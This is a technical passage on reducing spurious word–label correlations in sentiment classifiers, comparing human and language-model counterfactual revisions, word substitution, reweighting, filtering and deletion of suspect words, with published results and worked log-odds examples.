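The weights also suggest that long reviews benefited mainly from larger weights on causal (opinion) words, rather than from broken associations. Wang and Culotta added up the changes in weight in texts that the old classifier got wrong and the new one got right. In full IMDb reviews, the weights of causal words grew by a total of 1.89 per review, while those of other words shrank by 0.73. In Kindle sentences, the weights of causal words grew by only 0.29, while those of other words shrank by 0.77.

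### Style transfer

A style-transfer program rewrites a text in another style, such as a more polite one, and is meant to preserve its content. If the style is sentiment, the program should turn a hostile review of a horror film into a favourable review of the same film.

Kaushik and colleagues tried four methods, published between 2017 and 2020, for flipping a review's sentiment by machine. They compared classifiers trained on original reviews plus machine-flipped ones with classifiers trained on original reviews plus human revisions, and with classifiers trained on the same number of reviews, all original. The test sets had equal numbers of positive and negative texts. The table shows the range of results across the four methods for two of the four classifiers.

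| Test texts | Classifier | Originals alone | With machine-flipped reviews | With human revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | SVM | 74.5% | 62.9–74.3% | 79.3% |
| Amazon | BERT | 80.0% | 61.8–78.4% | 83.3% |
| Twitter | SVM | 63.1% | 57.6–62.8% | 66.8% |
| Twitter | BERT | 72.6% | 62.7–79.3% | 82.8% |
| Yelp | SVM | 81.9% | 67.8–81.3% | 85.6% |
| Yelp | BERT | 84.3% | 77.1–84.7% | 86.6% |

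Training with machine-flipped reviews gave better accuracy than training on originals alone in only eight of 48 comparisons, which covered four methods, four classifiers and three test sets. Kaushik and colleagues write that it "often" did better, but their own table doesn't support this. Four of the eight gains were for a Bi-LSTM on tweets, where training on originals had given 50.7%, about as good as guessing. Two more were gains of less than half a point for BERT on Yelp. The other two, both for BERT on tweets, were substantial gains over a decent baseline. None of the 16 comparisons on Amazon reviews showed a gain.

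Human revisions led to higher accuracy than machine-flipped reviews in all 48 comparisons. It is unclear from the accuracies whether the programs failed to reverse the opinion, lost the neutral words or wrote bad text. The programs are also much weaker than today's language models, so the result is a poor guide to what automatic revision can do now.

### Revisions by language models

*CORE*, from 2022, uses GPT-3 to edit reviews. To vary the edits, the system first searches about eight million sentences from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp reviews for ones with the opposite opinion. GPT-3 receives words from those sentences, the instructions that the human editors followed in 2020, and four worked examples. In one hostile review, "this lamentable 5 minutes of Arnie" became "this spectacular 5 minutes of Arnie". The edit keeps "minutes", which had a negative weight in the 2020 experiment. CORE still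 relies on some human editing, because its search program learned from the 1,700 human-revised pairs.

In a hand check of 100 generated texts, 41% had the wrong label. Such errors do little harm to the cancellation, because a revised review that keeps "horror" and gets the opposite label still helps balance the word's counts across the two labels, even if the opinion hasn't changed. But the errors do weaken the link between opinion words and their correct labels. In the earlier invented example, "awful" had log-odds of −1.95 in the combined data. If 41% of the revised reviews had received a new label with no change to their text, that would shrink to −0.85.

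Losing neutral words causes the opposite problem, because it leaves part of the association in place. On a scale from 0 to 1, CORE's revisions had an edit distance of 0.51 from the originals, versus 0.16 for human revisions. If CORE's edits dropped "horror" from half of the revised reviews, regardless of label, the combined counts would be 65 positive and 85 negative. The log-odds would be −0.27, about a third of the original −0.85.

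CORE's data contained fewer words strongly linked to a label than the human-revised data did, which the paper presents as an advantage. But the words most strongly linked to a label in the human-revised data are ones like "great" and "bad", and wrong labels would weaken those links too.

The paper used the generated reviews to train DeBERTa, another pretrained network, on the full IMDb training set:

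| Reviews added to IMDb | IMDb | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | Human-revised IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Human revisions | 91.3% | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3 revisions without the search | 91.1% | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| CORE revisions | 91.2% | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 86.4% |

Despite the wrong labels, CORE beat human revisions on all three outside test sets. It scored about two points lower on the human-revised reviews and almost the same on the ordinary IMDb test. Broken associations probably don't explain much of its lead on the outside sets, because the added reviews made up only about 7% of the training set. By the counting argument, "horror" would keep about 86% of its log-odds even if every revision were perfect. More varied language is a likelier cause, which fits the earlier finding that edits need to be diverse.

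Later systems check more carefully whether the label flipped, though the check often depends on another model. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses a language model to revise a review, then runs a BERT classifier on the result. If BERT's prediction hasn't changed, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to five times. The feedback can be BERT's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced BERT's prediction, or written criticism from the language model itself.

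With the smallest generator, which has 7 billion parameters, BERT's prediction changed for 96% to 99% of the revised film reviews, depending on the feedback. A second classifier, RoBERTa, changed its prediction for 90% to 93%. With a generator of 70 billion parameters, the figures were 99% to 100% for BERT and about 94% for RoBERTa. The feedback loop seldom ran, averaging 0.13 extra rounds with the smallest generator and 0.01 with the largest.

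However, a changed prediction is only indirect evidence of a changed opinion. If BERT relies on "horror", a generator can flip the prediction by replacing it with "thriller". Feedback that lists BERT's most influential words might encourage this, and the revision would then remove the neutral word it was supposed to keep. The lower rates on RoBERTa suggest that some flips were specific to BERT. The paper's human ratings cover ten news articles and no film reviews, so they don't show whether the opinions in the revised film reviews changed.

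Wang and colleagues measure how much of a review is kept by comparing numerical representations of the whole original and the whole revision. The similarities for film reviews were between 0.80 and 0.90. These scores are hard to interpret because reversing the opinion should lower the similarity somewhat even if every neutral word stays. A direct check would count how many of the original's neutral words appear in the revision, which takes a few lines of code.

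The next table shows how useful the revisions from the smallest generator were for training, in comparison with human ones.

| Reviews added to the originals | Ordinary IMDb test | Human-revised test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 50.1% |
| Human revisions | 92.7% | 91.3% |
| Direct prompting, one attempt | 79.9% | 71.7% |
| iFlip, confidence as feedback | 87.9% | 71.1% |
| iFlip, written feedback | 90.7% | 72.0% |
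| iFlip, influential words as feedback (four versions) | 89.3–93.1% | 90.1–90.9% |

The best versions come within about a point of human revisions, a much better result than in 2021, but the baseline is suspiciously weak. In the 2020 experiment, BERT trained only on originals reached 87.4% and 82.2%, and human revisions raised its accuracy on ordinary reviews by only a point. Here they raised it by 15 points, so much of the improvement may come from more training data.

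The differences between the versions of iFlip are also puzzling. Revisions made with confidence feedback changed BERT's prediction about as often as those made with one of the word-based methods (96.4% and 96.8%), and they were about as similar to the originals. Yet training on one set gave 71.1% on human-revised reviews, and training on the other gave 90.3%. Either the quality measures miss something important or the results vary a lot between training runs. Wang and colleagues report a moderate correlation between quality and usefulness, but measuring changed predictions and similarity clearly can't replace training a classifier and testing it.

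A language model can also act as the judge, but it may be too generous. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), a study of low-resource and culturally specific language, compares human and GPT-4 ratings of generated sentiment flips on a scale up to 1. People gave 0.79 for how clearly the sentiment had changed and 0.68 for how natural the text sounded, while the GPT-4 judges gave 0.98 and 0.97. The GPT-4 judges were stricter about how well the flips preserved the rest of the meaning, giving 0.58 where people gave 0.78. The accompanying text contradicts the table on this last measure, since it describes people as stricter there too.

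Human annotators can be wrong too. In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), they accepted every label flip in a set of revised sentence pairs, while language models accepted fewer. The paper suggests that conspicuous inserted words may have swayed the annotators.

Bae and colleagues give the language model less choice over which words to change. They first measure which parts of speech matter most for accuracy, then list each sentence's words of those types in the prompt as the ones to change. This should help keep neutral words unchanged. But "script" and "masterpiece" are both nouns, so part of speech alone can't separate neutral words from opinion words.

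*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, a December 2025 study of sentence pairs, protects suspect words more strictly. A language model may edit only the first sentence, while the suspect phrase is in the second. Two language models must then agree that the new label is right. Because the phrase stays when the label changes, the link between them disappears by construction. The share of cases with "Nobody is" that were labeled a contradiction fell from 100% to 50%.

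A small network trained further on these pairs got both members of a pair right 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. When each round of training also included a fresh sample of ordinary pairs, it fell only to 88.4%. The same process generated the training pairs and the pairs used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on pairs that people revised. A film review has no separate sentence to keep unchanged, but a program could reject any revision that removes a listed neutral word.

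### Changing the neutral words and keeping the label

Substituting neutral words seems easier, since replacing "horror" with "crime" doesn't change a review's verdict, but the substitution has to work in both directions. Suppose 100 reviews contain "horror" and 30 of them are positive. Replacing the word with "crime" in half of the reviews, regardless of label, leaves 15 positive and 35 negative reviews with "horror". The log-odds of a positive label are still −0.85, and "crime" is now more associated with negative reviews too.

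If the training data also has 100 crime reviews, 70 of them positive, the program can swap "horror" and "crime" in half of the positive and half of the negative reviews of each genre, without changing any review's opinion. "Horror" then appears in 15 + 35 = 50 positive reviews and 35 + 15 = 50 negative ones. "Crime" also appears in 50 of each, so both words have log-odds of zero.

But if the horror reviews also mention zombies, "zombie" stays associated with negative sentiment. A careful substitution would have to change the whole subject of the review, including the plot, which is hardly easier than reversing the opinion. Substitution works better for names because "Spielberg" can become another director in most sentences without further changes, though the titles of his films may still identify him.

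A program can replace neutral words with random ones, so no one has to choose substitutes. When Kaushik and colleagues tested this, it raised an SVM's accuracy on other kinds of text by a few points but lowered BERT's. The method also relied on human revisions to identify which passages to leave unchanged.

### Resampling and reweighting

A program can also balance how often a word appears in positive and negative reviews without writing new text. If 30 positive and 70 negative reviews contain "horror", deleting 40 of the negative ones leaves 30 of each, but the classifier can no longer learn from the opinion words in the deleted reviews. Repeating positive reviews avoids this loss, but the classifier then trains on the same few texts several times and may learn their incidental details.

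Reweighting keeps all the reviews and changes how much each one counts in training. The program multiplies the error of each positive horror review by 50/30, or 1.67, and of each negative one by 50/70, or 0.71. Both labels then have a total influence of 50. By a standard formula, the square of the summed multipliers divided by the sum of their squares, this is worth about

$$\frac{100^2}{30 \times 1.67^2 + 70 \times 0.71^2} \approx 84$$

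equally weighted reviews, compared with 60 after deletion.

Methods of this kind usually divide the data into groups. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) describes the usual set-up for sentence pairs and fact-checking claims, with negation as the suspect feature. Each label has one group of texts with a negation word and one without. Models tend to do well in groups that follow the correlation and badly in the small groups that go against it, such as true claims containing "not". The set-up needs only two groups per label because it treats 17 negation words as one feature. Tracking ten words separately would give 1,024 combinations per label, and most of those groups would be empty in a set of 1,707 reviews.

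A multiplier that corrects one word's imbalance can also worsen another's. A positive review that contains both "horror" and "my" needs a larger multiplier to balance "horror". But "my" already appears too often in positive reviews, so the larger multiplier worsens its imbalance.

With thousands of neutral words, exact balance can be impossible. Let $c_i$ be +1 or −1 for the label of review $i$, let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the review contains neutral word $j$ and 0 if not, and let $r_i$ be its multiplier, which can't be negative. Balancing every word requires

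$$\sum_i r_i c_i x_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for every word } j$$

Now suppose that a linear classifier using only neutral words, with weights $v_j$, could put every training review on the correct side of zero. Its score for review $i$ is $z_i = \sum_j v_j x_{ij}$, so $c_i z_i$ is always positive. Multiplying each word's equation by $v_j$ and adding them up gives

$$\sum_i r_i c_i z_i = 0$$

A sum of terms that are never negative can be zero only if each term is zero, so every $r_i$ must be zero. The only way to balance all the words is to discard all the reviews. (If the classifier also uses a constant, it counts as one more word here, because the labels need balancing too.)

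A set of 1,707 reviews with several thousand neutral words probably meets this condition, since a linear classifier with more words than reviews can usually fit every label. It is still possible to approximately balance a short list of common words. Revised reviews avoid the problem because each has the same neutral words as its original but the opposite label, so a classifier that uses only those words cannot separate the two.

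Schwartz and Stanovsky include filtering among the balancing methods they criticise. A filter removes examples that are easy for an existing model, because easy examples are assumed to contain shortcuts. But a stronger model learns subtler correlations, so the next filter has to remove more. On SWAG, a filtered collection of questions about what happens next, the first models scored 59%, and BERT later reached 86%. If filtering continues with ever stronger models, the remaining examples will eventually contain nothing a model can learn. Filtering sentiment data would probably also delete plainly worded reviews, since words like "awful" make them easy to classify.

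They acknowledge that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve accuracy elsewhere. As one alternative, they propose letting a classifier abstain. They gave a RoBERTa model a sentence in which a film, to the writer's "great surprise", turned out different than expected. The writer could have been pleased or disappointed, but the model labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. An option to abstain would make a classifier less likely to rely on a weak clue, although a classifier this confident wouldn't use it.

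### Deleting the suspect words

The simplest method is to drop "horror", "script" and the other spuriously correlated words from the vocabulary. A bag-of-words classifier then can't use them, and no text needs rewriting. This works best for a short list of words that aren't needed to classify sentiment, such as directors' names.

Deleting a word may not remove the association, because other words that occur with it can take on its weight. If "Steven" and "Spielberg" always occur together and share a weight of 1.5, "Steven" takes on nearly all of that weight when "Spielberg" is deleted. Similarly, deleting "horror" leaves "zombie" and "slasher" to indicate the genre. Revised reviews cancel the associations of all these words at once if the editor leaves the words in place.

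Wang and Culotta don't expect deleting suspect words to improve accuracy on a random sample from the training source, because the old correlations still help there. They compare accuracy on texts where those words mislead the classifier with accuracy on texts where they help. If the gain on the first group equals the loss on the second, deletion raises overall accuracy only when the first group makes up more than half of the new texts. Deletion can still be worthwhile below that share if errors on the first group matter more, as they may in a filter for abusive comments.

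Deleting a word also removes any legitimate use it had. "Not" and "Gatsby" are the clearest of the earlier examples, and "works" becomes another when someone applies a film-review classifier to appliance reviews.
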